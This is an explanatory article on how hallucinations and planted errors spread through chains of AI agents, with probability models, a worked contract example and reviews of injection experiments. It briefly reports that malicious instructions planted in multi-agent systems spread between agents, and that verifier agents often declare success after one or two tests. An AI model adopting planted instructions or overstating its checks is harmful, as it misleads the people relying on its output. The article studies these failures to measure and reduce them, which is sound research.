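# Error cascades in chains of AI agents, and whether fine-tuning each agent limits them

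## What an error cascade is and what fine-tuning each agent means

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and then writes new text in response to a user's input. In research on chains of these models, an agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine or a database, that produces one part of a larger piece of work. Developers often link several agents into a pipeline, where the output of one is the input to the next. For example, one agent reads documents, another works on what the first wrote, and a third turns the result into a report. A handoff is the point where text passes from one agent to the next. Upstream means earlier in the pipeline and downstream means later.

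An error cascade occurs when one agent makes an error and later agents accept it and build on it, so that it reaches or shapes the final output. Often the error is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the model's sources. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a hallucination as a trajectory through the chain, along which it can grow, weaken or be corrected. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune each agent, which means training it further for its own role, in the hope that specialists make fewer errors than a general model that is only assigned the role.

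Definitions of "agent" vary. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term for systems in which the model decides what to do next, and calls a chain with a fixed order of steps a workflow. Many pipelines in the literature on cascades are workflows by this definition, though their designers call the parts agents.

### Why developers build pipelines

The simplest reason to use a chain is to divide the work. A chain of fixed steps takes longer than a single call to a model, but each call handles an easier task. Anthropic recommends the pattern for jobs that split cleanly into parts, such as writing an outline, checking it and then writing the document.

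Another reason is that a model's output can get worse as its context, meaning all the text it has available when it writes, fills with irrelevant material. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while it diagnoses a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to the agent's context. A separate lookup agent can read all of them and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that the support agent needs.

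Pipelines also let developers put a small, cheap model in a simple role and save the expensive one for hard work. However, Barrak (2025) notes in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* that lighter models are less effective at planning and critical analysis, the roles where a bad decision does a lot of damage.

Even so, a pipeline is not the natural default. In Anthropic's testing, multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic compares such arrangements to a game of telephone, in which each handoff loses some fidelity. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only when they bring a material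 improvement.

Short contexts make pipelines attractive, but they also make cascades possible. A 50-token summary takes little compute to read because it leaves out the evidence behind it. The designer decides how much evidence each handoff passes on. In the software that OpenAI's *Handoffs* documents, the next agent receives the entire previous conversation by default, and the developer can add a filter that removes parts of it, such as every record of a tool call. At the other extreme, *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes chains in which each agent receives only the text its predecessor wrote, with no source documents and no indication of how certain any of it is.

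### A wrong date passes through four agents

In an invented example, a company asks a pipeline of four agents by what date it must give notice to leave a supply contract. Under clause 2, the contract starts on 1 September 2024 and runs for three years. Under clause 9, it renews for three more years unless one side gives notice at least three months before the end. The term therefore ends on 31 August 2027, and the last day for notice is 31 May 2027. The file also contains an amendment about delivery charges, dated 1 November 2024.

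The extractor has the whole file in its context and is instructed to fill in a form with the start date, the length of the term and the notice period. It enters 1 November 2024 as the start date. It could have compared this date with clause 2, which was in its context, but its instructions did not ask for the clause that supports the date, so nothing prompted the comparison.

The analyst gets only the form. It adds three years, subtracts three months and arrives at 31 July 2027. Checking its arithmetic or whether the form looks plausible would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct and many contracts start on 1 November. The analyst could find the mistake only by checking the contract, which it does not have.

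The writer gets the deadline and an instruction to advise a busy manager in plain words. It writes that the company has until the end of July 2027 and advises collecting competing offers in June before deciding. The start date no longer appears in the text. The writer can check that its advice fits the deadline, but it can't send a question back up the chain, and its instructions are about clarity and length.

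The reviewer gets the memo and the analyst's calculation. The dates in the two match, the advice follows from them, and the tone suits the reader, so the reviewer approves the memo. By the time the manager acts in July, the last day for notice has passed, and the company is bound until August 2030.

Singh and Pawar built a real pipeline with the same structure. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios from the researcher's output alone, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks internal consistency without access to the filings. In their illustration, the analyst computes a growth rate from a false figure for Boeing's costs, the writer turns that rate into a sentence about supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the conclusion.

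Giving the reviewer the contract would have helped, but it would not have guaranteed a correct review. Anthropic lists verification by a separate agent among the patterns that work well across many fields, but says its main failure is that the verifier declares success after running only one or two tests and seeing them pass.

The memo never mentions 1 November 2024, so a search for the wrong date would find nothing in it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an error as having spread when another agent adopts it, even if that agent doesn't repeat it. An agent has adopted a false claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold once the claim was removed or negated. The July deadline no longer holds once the start date is corrected, so all three downstream agents had adopted the error, even though the writer never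 stated the wrong date.

### Inherited errors, fresh errors and misunderstandings

From the analyst onward, every agent in the example worked from a false input and made no mistake of its own. The same bad memo could have resulted from an error that began with the analyst, if the extractor had copied the right start date and the analyst had miscounted the months. It could also have resulted from a misunderstanding between agents, without any false statement at the start. The extractor might have passed on "31 August 2027" under the label "notice / end date", meaning the end of the term, and the analyst might have taken it for the last day to give notice. The date would be true and the analyst would have copied it accurately, but the advice would still be wrong.

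Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a real misunderstanding between agents. In early versions, a lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The remedy was a fuller task description, with an objective, an output format and clear boundaries; better factual knowledge in the subagents would not have helped.

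Telling inherited errors from new ones requires checking the output of every stage. Barrak did this for a chain of planner, executor and critic on multiple-choice questions, where each stage gives a letter that the researcher can compare with the answer key. A stage makes a repair when it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and does harm when it does the reverse. The origination rate, e, corresponds to harm and is the probability that an agent introduces an error when its input is correct. The recovery rate, r, corresponds to repair and is the probability that an agent removes or corrects an error already in its input.

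An answer key doesn't always show which agent caused an error. Barrak's rule attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three answers are wrong, even if the executor discarded the planner's wrong letter and picked a different wrong one. Errors are even harder to trace in a memo or a legal summary, because it contains many claims and has no answer key.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to the source

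A statement can be false about the world, or it can depart from the material the model was supposed to use. This distinction matters more in a chain than in a single model. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) gives the usual names for the two errors, factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, objects that this grouping conflates hallucination with factuality, and defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or with its input. The choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

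After the first handoff in a pipeline, the two standards can give different results. Xie and colleagues count the messages an agent receives from upstream as part of the evidence to which it should be faithful. The extractor failed both standards, since its date was wrong and contradicted the contract. The analyst's deadline was also false, but it was faithful to the form, as the memo and the approval were to their own inputs. A checker that compared each agent's output with that agent's input would therefore flag only the extractor. Faithfulness is a virtue in a model that summarises a reliable document, but it also carries an upstream error intact to the end of a pipeline.

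### A role by prompt and a role by training

Most pipelines assign roles by prompt. The developer places a paragraph of instructions at the top of the agent's context ("you are a contract analyst; use only the figures supplied") and leaves the model unchanged. Singh and Pawar used one model, gpt-4o-mini, for all four of their agents, with a different prompt for each. The developer can change a role just by editing its prompt. Anthropic observes that a support agent needs to be empathetic and a code reviewer critical, and that separate prompts produce more consistent results than one agent switching between the two.

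Fine-tuning gives an agent its role by training the model further on a narrower task. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that its original training set and that its behaviour depends on. The agent usually still gets a prompt, but how it carries out its role no longer depends on the prompt alone.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs paired with good responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. For the extractor, the examples would be contracts paired with correctly completed forms. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* puts the minimum at ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones. People can write the examples, or the developer can collect a large model's best outputs and train a small model to imitate them, which suits a pipeline that uses cheap models in narrow roles.

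Reinforcement learning needs a way to score responses, but no example answers. In the process OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the model never succeeds at the task, the method has nothing to reinforce. Lucky guesses are also a problem, because they raise the reward even though the reasoning was wrong.

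A pipeline can also reach the right answer by luck, despite an agent's mistake. Many researchers train with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the pipeline's final answer is right. If the company had asked only whether its contract would still be in force in January 2027, the extractor's wrong start date would still have led to the right answer, "yes", and an outcome reward would have reinforced the mistake.

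Retraining every weight of a large model once per role is expensive, so developers often train adapters. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a small correction, which Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* writes as

W′ = W + γBA

where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices, the only part that training changes. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two together hold about 131,000, or less than one per cent of that. Because the base model stays frozen, an operator can keep a single copy and swap adapters as the work moves along the chain, a use that AWS's *LoRA*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation, lists among the reasons to choose the method.

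Per-agent fine-tuning means that each role gets its own weights or its own adapter. The alternative is to train one set of weights and use it in every role. In reinforcement learning, a model's rule for choosing outputs is called a policy, so researchers say the first approach uses separate policies and the second uses a shared policy.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform, which no longer takes new users, so a developer starting now would have to use another company's service or fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

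### Better agents and a better system

Whether fine-tuning each agent limits cascades involves two questions. The first is whether an agent fine-tuned for its role makes fewer errors than the same model with only a prompt. The second is whether this lowers the system-level failure rate, which is the share of tasks on which the pipeline's final output is wrong. Fine-tuning can reduce individual agents' errors without lowering the system-level failure rate.

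In the contract example, training the analyst on thousands of correct date calculations, until it almost never miscounts a month, would leave the memo exactly as wrong as before, because the analyst had not miscounted. Training the reviewer on well-edited memos would not help either, because clause 2 would still be missing from its context. Training the extractor would help, and this is the strongest argument for fine-tuning, because later agents don't need to catch an error that was never made. Even then, small error rates compound along a chain, and the result depends on what the downstream agents do with the remaining errors.

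Training could make matters worse here. If every form in the analyst's training examples is correct, the analyst gets plenty of practice using forms but none flagging bad ones. Its origination rate and recovery rate could then both fall. Whether this happens needs to be measured, and probably depends on the examples.

Changing one agent also changes what it passes to other agents. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent in its research system could unpredictably alter how the subagents behaved, and concluded that success "requires understanding interaction patterns, not just individual agent behavior". Before fine-tuning, the extractor might have added a remark under the form, such as "amendment of 1 November 2024 attached". Fine-tuning it on forms without such remarks would remove the only clue later agents had that the start date might belong to another document. A developer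 who scored only the extractor's forms would see an improvement and miss this loss.

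## What probability models say about errors along a chain

The most common estimate of the probability that a chain succeeds is pⁿ, where n is the number of steps and p is the probability that each step succeeds. By this formula, four agents that are each right 90% of the time produce a correct final output on 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes consensus among agents as a remedy, uses the formula to show that 99% accuracy per step leaves only 36.6% of 100-step workflows correct.

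The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the final answer is right only when every step is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sets out both assumptions in a formal proof. The second assumption rules out repair, so a reviewer could never correct an analyst's mistake.

Independence is just as doubtful, because some tasks are harder than others for every agent. Suppose all four agents are always right on 80% of tasks and right half the time on the other 20%. Each agent's accuracy is still 90%, but the chain gets 81% of tasks right instead of the 66% expected under independence, because the errors are concentrated in the same 20% of tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that dependence can also make the chain's accuracy lower than pⁿ, so the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit.

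### Two rates instead of one

A better model allows for repair by using both the origination rate e and the recovery rate r. Let xᵢ be the probability that the work is wrong after stage i. It can be wrong because it arrived wrong and the agent didn't repair it, which has probability xᵢ₋₁(1 − r). Or it arrived right and the agent introduced an error, which has probability (1 − xᵢ₋₁)e. Adding the two gives

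xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁(1 − r) + (1 − xᵢ₋₁)e

If the source documents are correct, x₀ is zero. With e = 0.10 and r = 0.30, the first agent leaves 10% of tasks wrong. The second agent repairs 30% of those, which leaves 7% of all tasks wrong, and introduces errors into 10% of the 90% that arrived correct, which adds another 9%. After two stages, 16% of tasks are wrong. The table extends the calculation to the fourth stage and repeats it for other rates.

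| Rates | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.10, r = 0 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
| e = 0.10, r = 0.30 | 10.0% | 16.0% | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| e = 0.05, r = 0.30 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| e = 0.07, r = 0 | 7.0% | 13.5% | 19.6% | 25.2% |

With r = 0, the equation reduces to the pⁿ formula, so the first row ends at 34.4%. A recovery rate of 0.30 removes more than a third of those failures.

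Fine-tuning that reduces each agent's own errors can still raise the pipeline's failure rate if it makes the agents less likely to correct errors they receive. Suppose it lowers each agent's origination rate from 0.10 to 0.07, but also makes the agents accept whatever they receive, so that their recovery rate falls from 0.30 to zero. A developer who tests the agents one at a time on correct inputs will find that each makes 30% fewer errors, but the pipeline will fail on 25.2% of tasks instead of 21.8%.

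In a chain of four, the loss of recovery has to be large for this to happen. With e at 0.07, the pipeline does worse than before only if r drops below about 0.10. Longer chains tolerate less. Solving the equation for n stages gives

xₙ = e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)ⁿ]

and as n grows, the failure rate settles at e/(e + r), where only the ratio of the two rates matters. Take agents whose training moves e from 0.10 to 0.07 and r from 0.30 to 0.15. Four of them in a row fail on 20.0% of tasks, which is better than the original 21.8%. Six of them fail on 24.7%, which is worse than the 23.8% of six untrained agents. The same training helps a short pipeline and harms a slightly longer one.

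Preventing errors sometimes helps more than improving recovery. Starting from e = 0.10 and r = 0.30, halving the error rate e lowers the failure rate of a four-agent chain to 11.7%, while doubling the recovery rate r lowers it only to 14.2%. No agent checks the last one's work, so its errors reach the output however high r is.

For the same reason, the benefit of training an agent depends on its position in the chain. If the last agent never introduced an error, the failure rate would fall from 21.8% to 13.7%. If the first agent never introduced one, the rate would fall only to 19.6%, because later agents already repair many of the first agent's mistakes. When later agents cannot repair an error, as with the start date in the contract pipeline, r is zero and every error reaches the final output. Making any one of the four agents perfect then lowers the failure rate from 34.4% to 27.1%.

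The equation has some experimental support, though it comes from single models revising their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion in terms of accuracy, where 1 − e is the chance that a language model keeps a right answer when asked again and r is the chance that it corrects a wrong one. They put questions from eight datasets to eight language models over five rounds, each time passing on only the previous answer. They estimated the rates from a single round of correction and used them to predict the whole accuracy curve, which was close to the measured one. When they varied the starting accuracy, it always converged to the same final value, as the equation implies.

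These conditions suit the equation well because the same model does the same task in every round, with the question always in its context. In a pipeline, each role has its own task and its own rates, so the result supports the form of the equation but gives no reason to expect one value of r along the whole pipeline.

There is also some evidence that e and r trade off against each other. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) reports that when researchers use prompts or worked examples to make a language model keep more of its right answers, it corrects fewer of its wrong ones, and vice versa. But the paper also found that changing the format of the data for supervised fine-tuning improved self-correction, so a developer may be able to choose training examples that avoid a bad trade-off.

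The equation also leaves out history, and earlier errors may make new ones more likely. Wang and colleagues cite SWE-agent, a coding system in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded in 90.5% of cases, but in only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain part of this difference, since they make both the first failure and later ones more likely. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues also cite, is more convincing because the researchers themselves put wrong outputs into a model's history. The model's later accuracy fell.

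Some errors also cannot be repaired, such as a payment that an agent has already sent. Wang and colleagues add a state for this, so that a run can be clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their example, each step has a 3% chance of contaminating clean work and a 5% chance of turning contaminated work into an irreversible failure. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure them. Recovery has a larger effect here than in a chain of four because about 95% of runs pick up at least one error in 100 steps, and the outcome depends on how soon an agent removes it.

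### A false claim as an infection

In many multi-agent systems, work can flow back to earlier agents. In a group chat, for example, agents read one another's messages over several rounds, so an error can return to the agent that started it. Xie and colleagues therefore use a model from epidemiology, treating a false claim as a disease that spreads from agent to agent.

The model follows a single false claim. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent takes up the claim from one neighbour that has already adopted it. The decay rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim again. If every neighbour gets one independent attempt per round, the probability that agent i escapes them all is the product of the terms 1 − βsⱼ(t), taken over every agent j whose messages it reads. The update is then

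sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

where the first term covers agents that keep the claim and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. There is no origination rate here, because the claim is already in the system at the start. In a pipeline where each agent writes once and reads only its predecessor, 1 − β plays the part of the recovery rate for that one claim.

To find out when a small error grows, Xie and colleagues look at the first rounds, when every sᵢ is close to zero. Products of small numbers are then negligible, and the update simplifies to

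s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t)

Here s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j. Multiplying by the same matrix round after round eventually makes the list grow or shrink at a steady rate, which depends on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A, the rate is 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round. It exceeds 1, and the error grows, when

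βρ(A) > δ

The condition also applies outside language models. *Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) derives the same growth factor for a disease spreading on a fixed network.

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran groups of five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials for each arrangement. They recorded coverage, the share of agents that had adopted the planted item. The table gives their fitted values and each arrangement's spectral radius.

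| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with a hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Mesh, where everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.020 | at least 1 with any link back | at least 0.85 | 0.82 |

For the star and the mesh, βρ(A) is far above δ, and the item reached almost every agent, as the condition predicts. The condition gives the wrong answer for the one-way chain. In the paper's appendix, each agent in the chain links only to the next one, so all the 1s in A lie on one side of the diagonal, which makes every eigenvalue zero. Since 0 is less than 0.005, the condition implies that a small error dies out, but coverage in the experiment reached 0.92.

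The update equation can be applied to a chain. With the fitted β and δ and the claim planted in the first agent, four rounds of the update give a coverage of 0.93. The condition is a poor guide to a short chain, however, because it concerns the long run. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the standard definition of an epidemic threshold as the value that separates diseases that die out over time from diseases that persist. In a one-way chain the claim would eventually die out, because no agent can pass it back to the first. But with δ at 0.005, the first agent's probability of holding the claim takes about 140 rounds to fall by half, and a pipeline of five agents finishes after four handoffs.

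Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013) found in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks* that the spectral radius falls as more of a network's links become one-way. The condition is therefore least useful for one-way arrangements, which most pipelines have. It can also rank arrangements wrongly. Adding one link back to a chain raises ρ(A) from 0 to 1 and changes the prediction from safe to dangerous, but in the experiment the chain with links back had lower coverage than the one-way chain.

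A positive margin can also mislead. Xie and colleagues report the margin βρ(A) − δ for one star system and one mesh system, with and without a filter on the messages between agents. The filter cut final coverage from about 0.8 to between 0.04 and 0.18, but the margin stayed above zero in every case. With δ fitted at zero, any β above zero satisfies the condition, even one so small that errors spread little before the work ends. Xie and colleagues describe their criterion as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

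The fitted values are weaker evidence than the close fit suggests, because each fit adjusts two parameters to four data points. Each fit also starts every agent at the average coverage after the first round, so it doesn't test whether the model can reproduce the error's progress from the first agent to the last. The planted item was a random codeword with no meaning, so β in this experiment measures the rate at which agents copy a string. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs with realistic malicious instructions, two chain systems gave different values of β (0.985 for LangChain and 0.593 for MetaGPT), so the arrangement of the agents alone doesn't determine how readily they adopt a claim.

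A model by Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, suits one-way pipelines better. They run each task twice, once as normal and once with an error added, and score how far each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From these pairs they estimate how strongly each agent passes a difference on. If W is the matrix of those strengths, the total effect of an error is

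I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

where L is the number of links in the longest path. Each power of W collects the effects that travel along paths of that length. Because no path is longer than L, the sum ends, and the calculation needs no assumption about the long run. Yu and colleagues treat a fixed number of feedback rounds in the same way, by counting each turn an agent takes as a separate point in the chain.

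For example, if each of the three handoffs in a chain of four agents passes on 90% of an error, about 73% (0.9³) of the first agent's error reaches the last agent. A direct link from the first agent to the last that passes on another 20% raises the total to about 93%.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on six workflows and three base models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured susceptibility averaged 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a regression that skips the individual agents. This is good evidence that measurements of single agents can predict how errors travel through a system. But the scores measure how far an output moves when someone plants an error, not the probability that the final answer is wrong, so estimating the system-level failure rate still requires e and r.

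### Agents that miss the same errors

Adding another reviewer looks like an easy way to raise recovery. Suppose two checkers read the same memo and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1% of the time. More generally, the probability that both miss it is

m² + c × m(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each checker and c is the correlation between their misses. With c = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second checker, which catches 90% of errors when tested alone, catches only 45% of the errors that get past the first.

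Singh and Pawar's state model multiplies an error's chances of getting past each of three successive checks and predicts that 10.6% of errors will get past all three. In their measurements, 16.2% did. Checks that tend to miss the same errors would produce such a gap, though other causes could too.

Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, while random choices would agree a third of the time. On the larger one, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time,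 compared with 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the larger leaderboard, a shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to this agreement and a shared developer about 7, after adjusting for the models' size and accuracy. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore removes only part of the overlap in errors.

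Their measure shows which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, which the calculation for two checkers requires. It still matters for cascades, because a reviewer that works out a date afresh and reaches the same wrong date as the analyst appears to confirm it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models err together when judging which of two responses is better, using trusted labels to identify errors. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a mean error correlation of 0.21. For n judges with mean correlation c, the equivalent number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)c), so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of items, but their errors had a mean correlation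 of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine judges. Their mean correlation was 0.39, and together they provided as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

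These findings suggest that roles tuned from one base model will share many errors. Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard included models that individuals had fine-tuned from other developers' base models, and models with the same architecture still agreed more on wrong answers. In a closer comparison, Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 across different models. When Hossain and colleagues trained one adapter for each of three base models, the mean correlation among the judges fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

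The evidence on shared origins is mixed. On one of two datasets, Hossain and colleagues found that judges from the same model family shared fewer errors than judges from different families. More importantly, all their adapters were trained for the same job. An extractor and a reviewer would be trained for different jobs on different examples, which might make them share fewer errors. Neither paper tested this.

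A developer could instead give the reviewer a very different base model. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of 0.07, compared with 0.42 for leading models from different companies. The small models were less accurate, averaging 66% against 89% for the leading models. On these averages, a leading judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 5% of items, roughly the same as two leading judges. The lower correlation offsets the small model's lower accuracy on this measure, but the small model would also raise many more false alarms.

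Two checkers can also miss the same error because they read the same text. In the contract pipeline, any two reviewers without clause 2 would have missed the error, even if their models came from different companies.

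## Experiments that follow an error down the chain

Researchers can measure recovery directly by planting an error at a chosen point in a pipeline and following it downstream. With this kind of injection experiment, they don't have to work out afterwards which agent was at fault. Singh and Pawar planted altered figures in a financial pipeline, and Xie and colleagues planted a false notice in six different multi-agent systems. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi and colleagues instead followed the errors that three models made on their own.

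The results seem to contradict one another. In Singh and Pawar's unchecked pipeline, 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report. In five of Xie and colleagues' six systems, every agent adopted the false notice. But in Jamshidi and colleagues' three-agent chains, the average error score fell by about a third between the first agent and the last.

### Altered figures in a financial pipeline

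Singh and Pawar used FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about company filings with expert answers. They dropped ten questions that produced no usable numbers and turned the other 140 into longer analytical tasks. Before the analyst agent read each extract written by the researcher agent, a program changed two or three of its numbers, 346 in all. The program raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The analyst, the writer and the reviewer then worked as usual, without the filings.

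In the Boeing example, the true cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the analyst used a false figure of $71.2 billion and calculated a rise of 8.3%. That implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before, so costs had really fallen by 4%, and the writer explained a rise that hadn't happened. The false figure is 12.8% above the true one, less than the 15% minimum change in the injection rules, so the example is probably an illustration and not one of the 346 tests.

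In the first experiment, the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, and a larger model, GPT-4o, checked their text for suspicious claims without access to the right answers. It flagged 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. A program that compared the numbers with the reference answers and with the researcher's original text did better, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. Neither method caught 82 of the 346 errors in the final text.

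A second experiment tested other models as auditors of the researcher's text, where errors are easiest to see. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four models caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts, probably because a profit margin that is ten points off looks odd, while a company of Boeing's size could plausibly have costs of $71 billion. An auditor that flagged every figure would score 100%, and Singh and Pawar don't report how often the auditors flagged correct ones.

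Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline hides errors by turning raw figures into calculations and then into prose. But a detector will also miss an altered figure that is no longer in the text. In their third experiment, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, they measured the share of altered figures still present after each stage.

| Text written by | No checks | Checks at every handoff |
|---|---|---|
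| Researcher, after the alteration | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

The first row is below 100% because the matching program missed some figures written in different units. Without checks, about a third of the altered figures had disappeared from the text by the time the writer finished. In the first experiment, the program's detection rate at that stage was 65.0%, almost the same as the share of altered figures still present here. The two experiments used different models, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that detection fell largely because figures dropped out of the text. Some of the 82 undetected errors may not have been in the final report.

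These numbers also give a rough recovery rate for each role. Without checks, the analyst removed about 5% of the altered figures it received, the writer 28% and the reviewer 8%, so no single value of r describes this pipeline. The writer's rate is probably higher mainly because it has to leave out many figures to produce a text of 300 to 500 words, rather than because it spots errors.

An error can remain in a report after the false figure is left out. If the writer drops the $71.2 billion but keeps the 8.3% rise, the report still depends on the false figure. Singh and Pawar searched only for the altered number, within a tolerance of 2%, so they would count this error as gone. The 60.7% may therefore understate how many of the altered figures shaped the final reports. The paired runs that Yu and colleagues use would show whether the conclusions changed even when the number had disappeared.

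Some figures disappeared because the right value replaced them. Singh and Pawar count 26.6% of the altered figures as corrected in the unchecked pipeline. If none of these also remained in their false form, about two thirds of the figures that disappeared were corrected and the rest were left out. The downstream agents had no filings to consult, so the right values presumably came from other parts of the researcher's text or from what the model had learned about the company in training.

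### Checks with access to the right answers

The third experiment compared the unchecked pipeline with one that had a single check after the reviewer and one that had a check at each of the three handoffs. The share of altered figures in the final report was 60.7% with no checks, 58.4% with the end check and 16.2% with checks at every handoff. Singh and Pawar conclude that when a developer verifies matters more than whether they verify at all.

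The experiment can't support this conclusion, because the end check couldn't change the report. It ran after the last agent had finished, and no agent corrected the errors it recorded. The difference of 2.3 percentage points between the end check and no check can therefore only be variation between runs. A fairer test would let the end check send the report back to the writer.

The checks at the handoffs also relied on reference values that would rarely be available in practice. Each check was a simple program that compared the numbers in an agent's output with these values and attached a correction before the next agent read the text. Of 266 interventions, only one rejected a correct value. A company that already had a reference value for every figure would have little need for an agent to extract them. Without those values, a checker would have to find each figure in the filing and could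 make the same mistake as the researcher. The 16.2% comes from checks that had the answers, so real checks would probably do worse.

The agents used the attached corrections unreliably. The first check flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, but 70.2% still appeared in the analyst's text. The counting method may explain part of this, because an analyst that wrote that costs were "$63.1 billion, not $71.2 billion" would still have the false number in its text. Singh and Pawar count 54.0% of the altered figures as corrected by the end of the pipeline. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the false number disappeared but the correct one did not replace it.

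Singh and Pawar also report lower quality with checks at every handoff. Those reports scored 3.93 for internal consistency, on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 4.44 for reports with the end check. This drop of 0.51 points is weak evidence that the extra checks reduce quality, because the unchecked pipeline scored 4.16, which is 0.28 points below the pipeline with the end check, even though the same process produced both sets of reports. Singh and Pawar also acknowledge that a fluent report built on a false figure scores higher than an accurate one with a gap in it.

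### Errors that get past the first check

In Singh and Pawar's state model, an error changes from a raw fact into a calculation and then into prose, with a fixed chance of escaping the check at each step. The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the altered figures, which gives the model's prediction of 10.6% for errors that escape all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

Singh and Pawar attribute the gap between this prediction and the measured 16.2% to rounding and changes of format. But 16.2% is the share of altered figures that remained in the final report, and agents had dropped some altered figures without being prompted by a check. The share that escaped every check was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction.

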